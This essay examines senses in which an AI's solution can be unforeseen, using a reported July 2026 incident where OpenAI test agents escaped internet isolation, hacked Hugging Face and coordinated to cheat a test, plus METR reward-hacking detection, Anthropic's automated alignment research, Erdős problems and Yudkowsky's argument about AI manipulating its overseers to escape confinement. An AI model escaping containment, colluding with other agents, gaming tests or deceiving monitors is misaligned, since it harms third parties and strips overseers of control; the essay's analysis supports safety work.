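In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Around 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack to try to cheat on their test. Jackson and Ford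 (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, take these figures from the investigation by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

People had predicted this type of behaviour in print. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that designers might wrongly assume that real infrastructure had no security flaws for a clever agent to find. Shortly before the incident, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. But a company cannot learn from such warnings which of its systems will fail or when.

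OpenAI does not seem to have expected this particular attack. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that it took place between 11 and 13 July, and that the company detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", but the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated to do it. OpenAI also wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both descriptions are fair, because people ordered the goal but not the means, and Lovelace's phrase about what we know how to order doesn't distinguish between the two.

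Yet some people at OpenAI had seen an early form of the behaviour. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, staff noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in May and blocked it, but agents kept finding ways to reach the internet. In early July the traffic caused an outage. The managers who dealt with it did not know that agents had been communicating or what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. So whether "the designers" expected the behaviour depends on whom the term includes, since in a large company one team's observation may never reach the people who set up the next test.

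Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from the company itself, and is weaker than the evidence on the attack.

### Writing expectations down first

Most of this evidence depends on what people remember expecting. A better method is to record expectations before the run. Each designer separately writes a dated list of the strategies the system might use, with a probability for each. The team keeps a full log of what the system does. Afterwards, someone who did not write the lists sorts the log into distinct strategies and marks which ones the designers had listed.

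If *n* distinct strategies appear and *m* of them were on the lists, the designers missed a share of 1 − *m*/*n*. Suppose a system uses five strategies in 200 attempts. The two that the designers had listed account for 190 attempts, and the other three account for ten. The designers missed 60 per cent of the strategies, but unlisted strategies appeared in only 5 per cent of attempts. Both figures are worth reporting, because a strategy that appears once in 200 attempts may be the one that causes harm.

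The lists should also include an entry for "something else". If the designers in this example had given it a 5 per cent chance, they would have judged the limits of their own foresight well without having foreseen any of the three strategies. (Estimating how many strategies have yet to appear at all is a different problem.)

The designers also have to agree how specific an entry must be. "It will find some way to cheat" would cover everything o3 did, and Krcah could have written "a high score without jumping" and still not foreseen the upside-down pole. It can also be hard to choose a category. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team and an alignment team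 might have listed the same event under different headings, or each might have left it for the other to list.

People and programs reading a log can miss cheating recorded in it. METR looked for cheating both by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it compared the methods on an older model, both found the same two cases, reading transcripts found two more, and inspecting scores found one more. It was sometimes unclear what to count. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were there, and METR decided to count that as reward hacking.

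METR also warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The log would then contain fewer unexpected strategies, which would make the designers' predictions look more accurate even as they missed more of what the system did.

### Careless designers and the safeguards they build

Even with a perfect record of what the designers expected, the number of surprises would depend as much on how carefully they had thought as on the system. A team that spent a week listing the solutions it expected would miss fewer than a team that spent an hour on the same system. Turing admitted that his own surprises came from slipshod calculation. Lehman and colleagues observe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about digital evolution, although new simulations still surprise them. A high rate of surprise therefore cannot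 by itself show that a system finds solutions that people could not have foreseen.

Abramson, whom Delacroix quotes, sets a stricter condition: the behaviour must be something that neither the creator nor someone with access to the same resources would foresee. A machine then gets no credit just because its maker was careless. But this loses the main advantage of the designer sense, because a dated list cannot settle what somebody could have expected.

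Designers' surprise is still worth measuring because designers build the safeguards. Ofria's first test let fast organisms through because he had not thought about the inputs. A software tester might have, but that did not make his test any better. OpenAI was in a similar position in July, and more embarrassingly, some of the knowledge was already inside the company.

But designers can sometimes guard against a solution without foreseeing it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself over time and removing any that would have outpaced its ancestors. That check worked whatever trick an organism was using. Cutting agents off from the internet is likewise meant to hold whatever they try, but at OpenAI it failed because the agents found weaknesses in the barrier itself. For safety, then, it is more important for designers to list the ways their safeguards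 could fail than to list every way a system might solve its task.

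## What could experts in the field have predicted?

A solution is unforeseen in the expert sense if competent people in the field could not have predicted it with the time and tools they had. Once experts have seen the result, hindsight bias makes them unreliable judges of whether they could have predicted it, so the only good evidence is a prediction somebody wrote down before anyone knew the answer.

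### Collecting predictions first

Social scientists have a way to find out what experts would have predicted about their experiments. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argued in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers should systematically collect predictions of their results, and built a website for doing so. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, a researcher posts a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters, mostly professors and graduate students, predict what the study will find. The researcher can compare the forecasts with the data afterward, or read them before running the study and measure more carefully whatever the forecasters were unsure about.

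Researchers usually compare a result with the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt want them to compare it with the average expert prediction as well. If experts expected a large effect and the study finds none, they learn something new, and a journal has more reason to publish the result.

Two of the three had already tried this in 2015. As Pope describes the experiment in Chicago Booth's *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better*, people online pressed the A and B keys quickly in 15 versions of the task, some offering money and others appealing to motives such as altruism. The researchers then asked 208 academic experts in economics and psychology, along with students and other non-experts, to forecast the result of each version.

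*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reports that the average expert forecast came close to the results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts predicted the results better than the non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions of the experiment.

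Some of the advantage of the average is arithmetic. If *n* experts make forecasts f₁, …, fₙ of a quantity whose true value is *y*, and f̄ is their average, then

(1/n) Σ(fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/n) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)².

The left side is the experts' average squared error. The last term measures how much they disagree and is never negative, so the average forecast always does at least as well as the experts on average. If people press the keys 2,000 times and two experts forecast 1,800 and 2,300, the experts are off by 200 and 300, but their average, 2,050, is off by only 50. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the average will beat nearly every expert, so the 96 per cent is a real finding.

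The experts in the key-pressing study knew all 15 versions and only had to predict how well each would work. Predicting how an AI will solve a problem is harder in one respect, because the expert must also think of the possible solutions. A survey can't list the right one without revealing it.

### Which experts, and what they are asked

Solutions can't be averaged like numerical estimates, but a group of experts still helps because any one of them might think of the answer. Suppose each of *n* experts independently has probability *p* of naming the solution. The chance that at least one of them names it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, a single expert will almost certainly miss the solution, but a group of fifty has a 64 per cent chance of including someone who names it. "An expert would not have predicted this" and "no expert would have predicted this" are therefore very different claims.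 The calculation depends on the experts thinking independently, however. If they all learned the same methods and try them in the same order, fifty of them may do little better than one.

Researchers running a forecasting study can't simply choose experts by reputation, because DellaVigna and Pope found that academics with more citations or higher rank did not make more accurate forecasts. Patent law avoids this problem by using a hypothetical "person skilled in the art", but researchers have to recruit real people.

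What experts can predict also depends on how much time they have. In ten minutes an expert can guess at a general approach, and in a day they can read the recent papers and sketch a method. With a year and a laboratory, they may find the solution themselves, which is no longer prediction. A study also has to specify whether the experts may use AI. If they can ask the system whose solution they are trying to predict, hardly anything will count as unforeseen. If they may not use any AI, the study tests experts without tools that many of them now use.

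Sourati and Evans (2023) tried to estimate, without surveying experts, which discoveries they would make. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, they trained models on published findings and on who had published them, so that the models could infer which ideas were within reach of working scientists. This improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400 per cent over models that used only the content of the research. They then used the method to look for promising hypotheses that scientists were unlikely to reach, which they called "alien".

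The first result suggests that much of what scientists discover next depends on who knows what, and is predictable to that extent. The evidence for the alien hypotheses is weaker, because a model's forecast that nobody will think of an idea for decades takes decades to check. Publications also leave out ideas that scientists considered and dropped, so experts may have already thought of some of the alien hypotheses and found them unpromising.

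### Anthropic's automated researchers

The closest thing to a direct test came in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents and human researchers the same kind of problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten "alignment failures", or ways a model behaves badly by its makers' standards. These included deception, in which a model lies when a user pressures it, and sycophancy, in which it gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

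For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour. It then received a score, read what the other agents had found, and tried again. Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

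The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. On each benchmark *b*,

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A method that raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60 per cent of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

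The human participants were 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way.

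On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues show that this took the agents 6.4 hours on average, ranging from almost no time for reward hacking to 14.5 hours for jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests. On deception, according to Anthropic, the six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, while the agents' best methods closed an average of 85 per cent over several runs. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result than the average proposal did, since Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better.

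Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, while the agents kept revising. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the highest score would on average be too high by about two and a half standard deviations of that error. Luck cannot explain everything, because on all ten failures the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the study can't separate how good the agents' ideas were from how many they tried. Chen and colleagues add that stronger researchers, such as those at the leading AI companies, might have done better.

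The researchers were asked for a method that works, not for a prediction of what the agents would do. The study therefore shows whether experts would have proposed the same thing as the agents. That is close to a prediction, but an expert might expect an AI to use a certain trick and still submit something they thought was better.

For deception, Chen and colleagues print the best human proposal next to the agents' best one. Both start from the observation that a model may say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then say it is Sydney when a user offers a tip for that answer. Both propose training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The human proposal concentrates on prompts where the model gives in. The agents' method uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether an inserted statement is true, so that the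 model learns to respond to the statement's truth instead of just contradicting whatever the user adds.

One of the six researchers predicted the general type of solution, in writing and within eight hours, but none predicted the exact method. Whether experts foresaw the solution therefore depends on which of the two we mean. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how often the human ideas matched the agents' methods on the other six failures.

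The agents mostly used familiar types of method. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one answer over another. The winning method for sycophancy also used activation steering, a known technique that adjusts a model's internal state as it works, to produce better training examples. Anyone who predicted before the experiment that the agents would refine methods from the literature would have been clearly right. The set-up encouraged this, because the agents began with a literature survey and had only half an hour of training for each attempt.

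Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how predictable the methods were by having three of Anthropic's models rate each idea on questions including, "Would a researcher predictably come up with this method, given the literature?" For sycophancy, the winning method got a novelty score of 39 out of 100, against 36 for the human ideas. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. They then reran the search on these two failures and let an agent train a method only if a judge rated it as surprising. The new winners got novelty scores of 64 and 66, and they matched or beat the earlier winners on the scores the agents were trying to raise. In a separate audit with open-ended conversations, the more novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

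The agents could therefore find less predictable methods when forced to, but they did not need such methods to beat the human ideas. AI judges gave these ratings, and nobody has checked them against what human experts would have predicted, so a score of 39 doesn't mean that 61 per cent of researchers would have thought of the method.

Experts seem to have been worse at predicting which ideas would work than at predicting the types of solution. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, though the researchers presumably expected their ideas to work. The agents had less need to predict success, since they lost half an hour on a failed idea.

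### What happened with the Erdős problems

Mathematicians often state their expectations long before anyone finds the answer, because a conjecture is a forecast of how a question will turn out. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and records which are still open.

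Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, built a test from 68 of the 652 open Erdős problems. Bloom chose conjectures that were interesting and difficult, and whose solution would earn a human a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the four other models settled none. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

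Epoch made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra settled five problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the five solutions that Epoch obtained:

| Problem | What mathematicians had on record | Astra's result | Bloom's first impression of the argument |
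|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erdős conjectured that the answer was yes | Disproof | Linear algebra, which he found more natural to restate in terms of lattices |
| 74 | Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that the answer was yes | Disproof | Elementary |
| 126 | Erdős asked for a better bound than the one he and Turán had proved | Proof of a much better bound | Three different proofs, all elementary and fairly short |
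| 548 | Erdős and Sós conjectured it in 1962, and others proved special cases | Proof | Surprisingly short and elegant |
| 571 | Others had proved many special cases | Proof | The hardest of the five, and not yet well understood |

Experts expected the wrong answer to Problem 1. It asks for *n* whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős, who began working on the question in 1931, when he was 18, conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for large enough *n* it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

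In two of the five cases, the mathematicians who posed the problem leaned toward the wrong answer, and in problem 548 they were right about the answer but could not prove it. Only Bloom recorded anything close to a prediction of what the proofs would look like. He wrote that a solution to any problem on his list would, with high probability, contain important new ideas, though some might prove surprisingly simple. He published this together with the first results, so it is not strictly a forecast. It is also hard to judge whether he was right. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem can be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

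An expert's ability to predict a result also depends on their tools. Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74 in all six of Epoch's attempts, at costs between $47 and $271. An expert with access to Astra and a few hundred dollars would very likely have predicted the answer correctly.

### Old results, borrowed ideas and new ones

Most of the Erdős problems that AI helped to solve earlier were easier than Bloom's 68, and mathematicians have said more about how the solutions worked. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems and learned that a solution was already in the literature. He and a colleague, Mark Sellke, then used it to find lost solutions to nine others. Within a few months, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through such literature searches. In many other cases the models combined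 existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician, and in at least two cases a model constructed an original proof.

Experts had already published the recovered solutions, so those had been foreseen. The combined theorems are harder to classify. Bloom says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and had solutions that were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. This suggests that a specialist who spent a few days on one of these problems might have predicted the approach, but hardly anyone had tried.

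Problem 1196 is different because people had tried to solve it. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve it in the spring of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard sequence of moves. The model began somewhere else, with a formula that mathematicians in neighbouring fields already knew well but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists. As with AlphaGo's move 37, the surprise was in where a familiar idea was used. A larger panel might not have helped much, because the experts were not thinking independently.

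The most celebrated case is the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about it. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Bloom counts this among the AI solutions to famous problems that had already been the subject of numerous papers, so it is fair to say that experts had looked hard for a solution and missed this approach.

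In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from an unreleased model, which made the evidence much larger and harder to interpret. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the claimed success rate is about 9 per cent. OpenAI published the prompts, and summaries of what the model had tried, for only ten of the proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Until people understand these proofs, they cannot say whether a specialist would have expected the methods.

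People may understand a proof without knowing who had the idea first. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Information Age, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, two experts had foreseen at least part of the solution, and nobody could have learned this from the published literature.

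### How often experts are surprised

Nobody has measured how often useful AI results are unforeseen by experts. The evidence suggests that experts usually miss the exact solution, often foresee its general type, and are surprised by the type in a minority of cases, though that minority could be small or large. The count of about 100 Erdős problems depends on which problems people chose to try and which successes they announced. Reporters wrote about problem 1196 because it was surprising, and the specialists who said it surprised them had already seen the proof.

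Open problems are also unrepresentative of most useful work. Experts have failed to solve them, so an AI's exact proof is almost bound to be one that nobody had predicted. The Anthropic study is closer to ordinary research, and its agents succeeded mainly by refining published methods over many trials. But it used small models and clear benchmarks, whereas Barnett and Gillen's examples of transformative tasks, such as curing cancer, have neither quick feedback nor a published method that only needs refining. Nobody in any of these cases asked a panel of experts to write down, before the AI started, how they thought it would succeed.

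## What could any human think of in principle?

Experts can miss a solution that someone else, with more time or better luck, could have thought of. In the any-human sense of "foreseen", a solution counts as foreseeable if even one human could in principle have thought of it. But "in principle" can be read so loosely that every solution qualifies.

The enumeration objection holds that no written solution could be beyond human beings, however clever the AI that found it, because someone with unlimited time could list every possible text, shortest first. With 26 letters and a space, any solution that fits into *n* characters would appear among the first 27 + 27² + … + 27ⁿ texts. Unlike in the search for prime factors, the person would have no way to check the entries.

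The list is useless because it also contains every mistake. It includes a text naming a molecule that cures a disease, but also texts naming molecules that do nothing or kill the patient, and the writer has no reason to prefer any of them. The any-human sense therefore needs another condition before it can exclude anything.

### What to add to "in principle"

A time limit rules out long solutions. There are about 10^143 texts of 100 characters. A billion computers, each writing a billion of them a second, would need about 10^125 seconds to write them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A time limit doesn't rule out short solutions, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which a beginner could point to by chance.

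We could also require a minimum probability that somebody has the idea within the time allowed. As with a panel of experts, the answer depends heavily on how many people we count and how independently they think. If each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of having an idea in a given year, any one person is very unlikely to have it, but the chance that somebody among eight billion independent thinkers does is more than 99.9 per cent. Some researchers propose restricting an AI from actions that have a low probability under ordinary human behaviour, but that probability measures what people usually do rather than what they could find.

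Neither limit rules out lucky guesses, so the person should also have some reason to think the solution would work. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one writer claims that with an endless notebook and endless time they could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the very fast-growing Ackermann function. They would still not understand the result in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world.

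A reasonable definition is that a person or group could think of a solution if, with stated tools and knowledge, they would have at least probability *p* of finding it within time *T* and of having a reason to expect it to work. It would be a mistake to demand much more understanding than that. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet he had excellent reasons to think his law of gravity was right. People can still argue about *p* and *T*. Some philosophers make the much stronger claim that some truths could not be found however large *T* is.

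### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has solved them yet, from mysteries, which will always elude us. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. No amount of training teaches rats to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept.

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that anyone who accepts modern biology should expect some things to be beyond human understanding. The genetic endowment that lets people grow arms and legs also prevents them from growing wings. If the mind is part of the same organism, whatever lets it form some theories should prevent it from forming others. Chomsky adds that even a mind that could form infinitely many ideas would have this limit, because an infinite set can still leave things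 out, just as the infinite set of English sentences contains no Greek ones.

This kind of argument would have led people to underestimate what humans could learn. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have reported that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and so could never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people now have a theory of curved space-time, and satellite navigation depends on it.

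Boudry and colleagues think Chomsky and those who agree with him have considered only a single, unaided brain. People extend their brains with writing, mathematics and computers, and by working with one another. Probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Chomsky himself remarks that people cannot navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match them with sophisticated instruments, which is a large concession if we care about what people can achieve and not only what they can do in their heads.

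Chomsky could reply that people have to invent the tools, so the limits of their minds may also limit which tools they invent. Boudry and colleagues answer that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody could show that, or that some combination will always be enough. Chomsky's argument makes it plausible that limits exist but gives us no way to tell which questions lie beyond them.

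### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He thinks a natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that human minds are closed to it.

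McGinn considers two routes to P. Through introspection we know our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. When we look at the brain, we see an object in space, and he thinks no spatial property could help us understand how that object is conscious. Scientists do posit things they can't see, but he thinks they form the new concepts by extending what they observe, as when they arrive at molecules by imagining very small objects. They also posit only what they need to explain their data. Physical data about the brain have physical explanations, so he thinks no one will ever reach P from those data.

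McGinn's limit comes from the kind of mind we have, so more intelligence would not remove it. He writes that our descendants could have far larger frontal lobes and still fail if they formed concepts the same way we do. Someone can also see clearly that a problem exists but be unable to grasp its answer.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to arrive at the true theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of it. Physicists cannot picture a particle in two places at once, but they have equations that describe its behaviour accurately. We might likewise arrive at a correct theory of consciousness that no one can make intuitive sense of.

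This is a good answer to what McGinn says about bewilderment, but his argument about how people form concepts does concern whether they can arrive at the theory. That argument has a weakness, because he admits our mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. Physicists use such concepts all the time, as when they describe quantum states with complex numbers, which nobody obtained by imagining a smaller version of something visible. Researchers can also study people's reports of their experiences together with measurements of their brains. McGinn would have to show that no theory reached by combining the two kinds of data could include P.

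### Deutsch on universal explanation

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything that has an explanation. He was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries, because brains and computers are already universal, able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks that claiming we lack anything else amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

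On Conversations with Tyler (2021), Deutsch said that we never understand anything fully but can always understand it better. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had told him that he would never understand the distribution of the prime numbers. Deutsch said this was the wrong standard.

Deutsch replies to the chimpanzee comparison that other animals don't explain things at all. He described Richard Byrne's observations of gorillas that had learned a complicated way to open a difficult food. Some had a disabled thumb that made one of the movements useless, but they still made it every time, as if they did not know what it was for. On this view, an ape is not a slightly weaker version of a human scientist. Deutsch told Nautilus that life without explanations can only have knowledge of things that affected whether its genes spread, whereas explanatory knowledge is universal.

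The gorillas are some evidence of a large gap between apes and people, but they aren't evidence about whether a similar gap separates people from some other possible mind. It is also doubtful that a barrier to our understanding implies anything supernatural. Electrons are beyond a dog's understanding without being supernatural, and McGinn holds that P is as ordinary as whatever links the liver to bile. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* turns the charge around, arguing that it is less scientific to deny that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

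Universality has the same defect as the endless list of texts. Someone who worked through an AI's computation on paper, as people could in theory do with Deep Blue's, might still have no idea why the answer was right. Using a computer would only make the work faster. If the computer may run the AI itself, the any-human sense again excludes nothing.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of reasonable alternatives to the theories they accepted, including alternatives that later scientists adopted. In 1800, for example, the evidence fitted Einstein's theory of gravity about as well as Newton's, but nobody had thought of Einstein's. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, explain that Stanford's argument is a version of the pessimistic induction that is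 about theorists instead of theories. The older version holds that many successful theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too.

The mere possibility of unconceived theories would prove little. As *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2021) explains, Stanford wants a reason to believe that such theories exist now, and he finds one in how often past scientists in nearly every field failed to conceive of alternatives. This inference is weaker if today's scientists are better at finding alternatives than their predecessors, and they may be, since there are far more of them and they have better instruments and computers. Stanford can still reply that scientists in 1800 also outnumbered those of 1600 and had better instruments, yet missed relativity.

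His argument is about whole communities at particular dates, so it doesn't show that human minds are closed to anything. To see what it does show, we have to distinguish between solutions that one person could find in a lifetime, solutions that people in a civilisation could find together, with their records, instruments and division of labour, and solutions that the same civilisation could find only after discovering some fact it lacks.

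No one in 1800 could have thought of relativity, because people had not yet worked out the mathematics of curved space or made the relevant discoveries about light. Similarly, the medieval observer baffled by a sketch of an air conditioner lived before anyone had discovered how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. They could have understood it if someone had explained it.

We know about Stanford's cases only because somebody eventually thought of the missing idea. They are therefore good evidence that a civilisation overlooks things it could understand, but none is an example of something people could never understand. Yudkowsky's claim that a pivotal act will depend on the AI having figured out things people don't know also requires only undiscovered facts. People might understand the plan once they learned those facts.

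### Are any useful domains closed to us?

Yudkowsky has left open whether some useful domains are beyond human understanding. He asks whether a superintelligence could do things that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. He sets aside the trivial point that people could simulate another mind by following rules on paper.

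Closure is harder to establish when the domain has to be useful. People build lasers and semiconductors with quantum mechanics, which most of them cannot picture, so being unable to picture a domain does not make it closed. A useful domain would be closed only if people could not even state and apply a theory of it. McGinn's example is a weak candidate, since anaesthetists make patients unconscious every day without knowing P.

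History can't show whether some ideas are permanently beyond us. Boudry and colleagues draw encouragement from ideas that once seemed absurd and now seem ordinary, such as that the Earth moves, but an idea we could never think of would not have appeared in the record. They also suggest that science may reach its limits gradually, like a walker in a swamp who finds each step harder than the last, rather than by hitting a wall. Someone who has been stuck on a problem for ten years can't easily tell whether progress has become very slow or impossible.

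A better test would use an AI that reliably solves problems in some domain by methods people don't understand. The AI would explain its methods as well as it could, and people and other AI systems would study the explanation and then attempt new problems. If the other systems improved and the people didn't, even after years of study with good tools, that would be evidence of closure. If people improved slowly, the domain would look more like Boudry's swamp. Chess grandmasters did something like a small version of this test when they learned from the program AlphaZero.

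The result would need careful interpretation, because people could fail to understand a poor explanation even in a domain that was open to them, and AI systems with similar training might share assumptions that the explanation left out. The proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 are not yet evidence either way, because mathematicians have had very little time to study them.

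## What can people recognise once they are shown it?

People can often judge a solution they could never have thought of and do not fully understand. A patient who knows no chemistry can tell that a headache has gone. The recognition sense concerns this ability, which anyone deciding whether to use an AI's plan depends on, because by then the plan already exists.

### Three moments of recognition

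People can recognise some solutions on sight, some after an explanation, and others only after testing them. Someone given 101 and 103 as the factors of 10,403 can confirm them with one multiplication. A chess player may reject a strong move at first and accept it after somebody shows the moves that follow. Chemists can describe a new drug's molecule and how it ought to act on the body, but with most new drugs, doctors still have to give the drug to some patients and compare them with others to find out whether it works.

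Waiting for an explanation or a trial before judging a solution has drawbacks. The writer of an explanation chooses what to leave out, so a reader who doubts the writer's honesty must also check the underlying facts. A trial requires less trust, but it exposes people to the solution's effects. If the harm is irreversible, recognising it during the trial is too late.

### The air conditioner

Suppose someone in the tenth century wants to cool a house. They understand the problem and may have sensible ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room. A time traveller then shows them the blueprint of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the room. Someone who does not know that a gas's temperature depends on its pressure has no reason to expect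 cold air, even if they can copy the blueprint perfectly.

Strong cognitive uncontainability is the name for this situation when an AI is in the time traveller's position. Let *K* be what people know and *F* some facts they lack. A system is strongly uncontainable for those people in a domain if it can find a good solution *S* there for which

P(*S* works | *S*, *K*) is low, but P(*S* works | *S*, *K*, *F*) is high.

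People shown the exact solution would still not expect it to work until they learned the missing facts. Ordinary uncontainability concerns only whether people can think of the system's options.

The tenth-century observer would not recognise the solution on sight. They could recognise it after an explanation, and would after trying it, because cold air is easy to feel. A chimpanzee would also feel the cold air, but no explanation would help it.

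Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner example in item 36 of *AGI ruin*, where he argues that confining an AI can work only while it is fairly weak. He reasons that people understand their own minds poorly, so a superintelligence could influence its operators with a strategy they might watch from start to finish without seeing why it worked. The missing facts *F* would then be about the people doing the checking.

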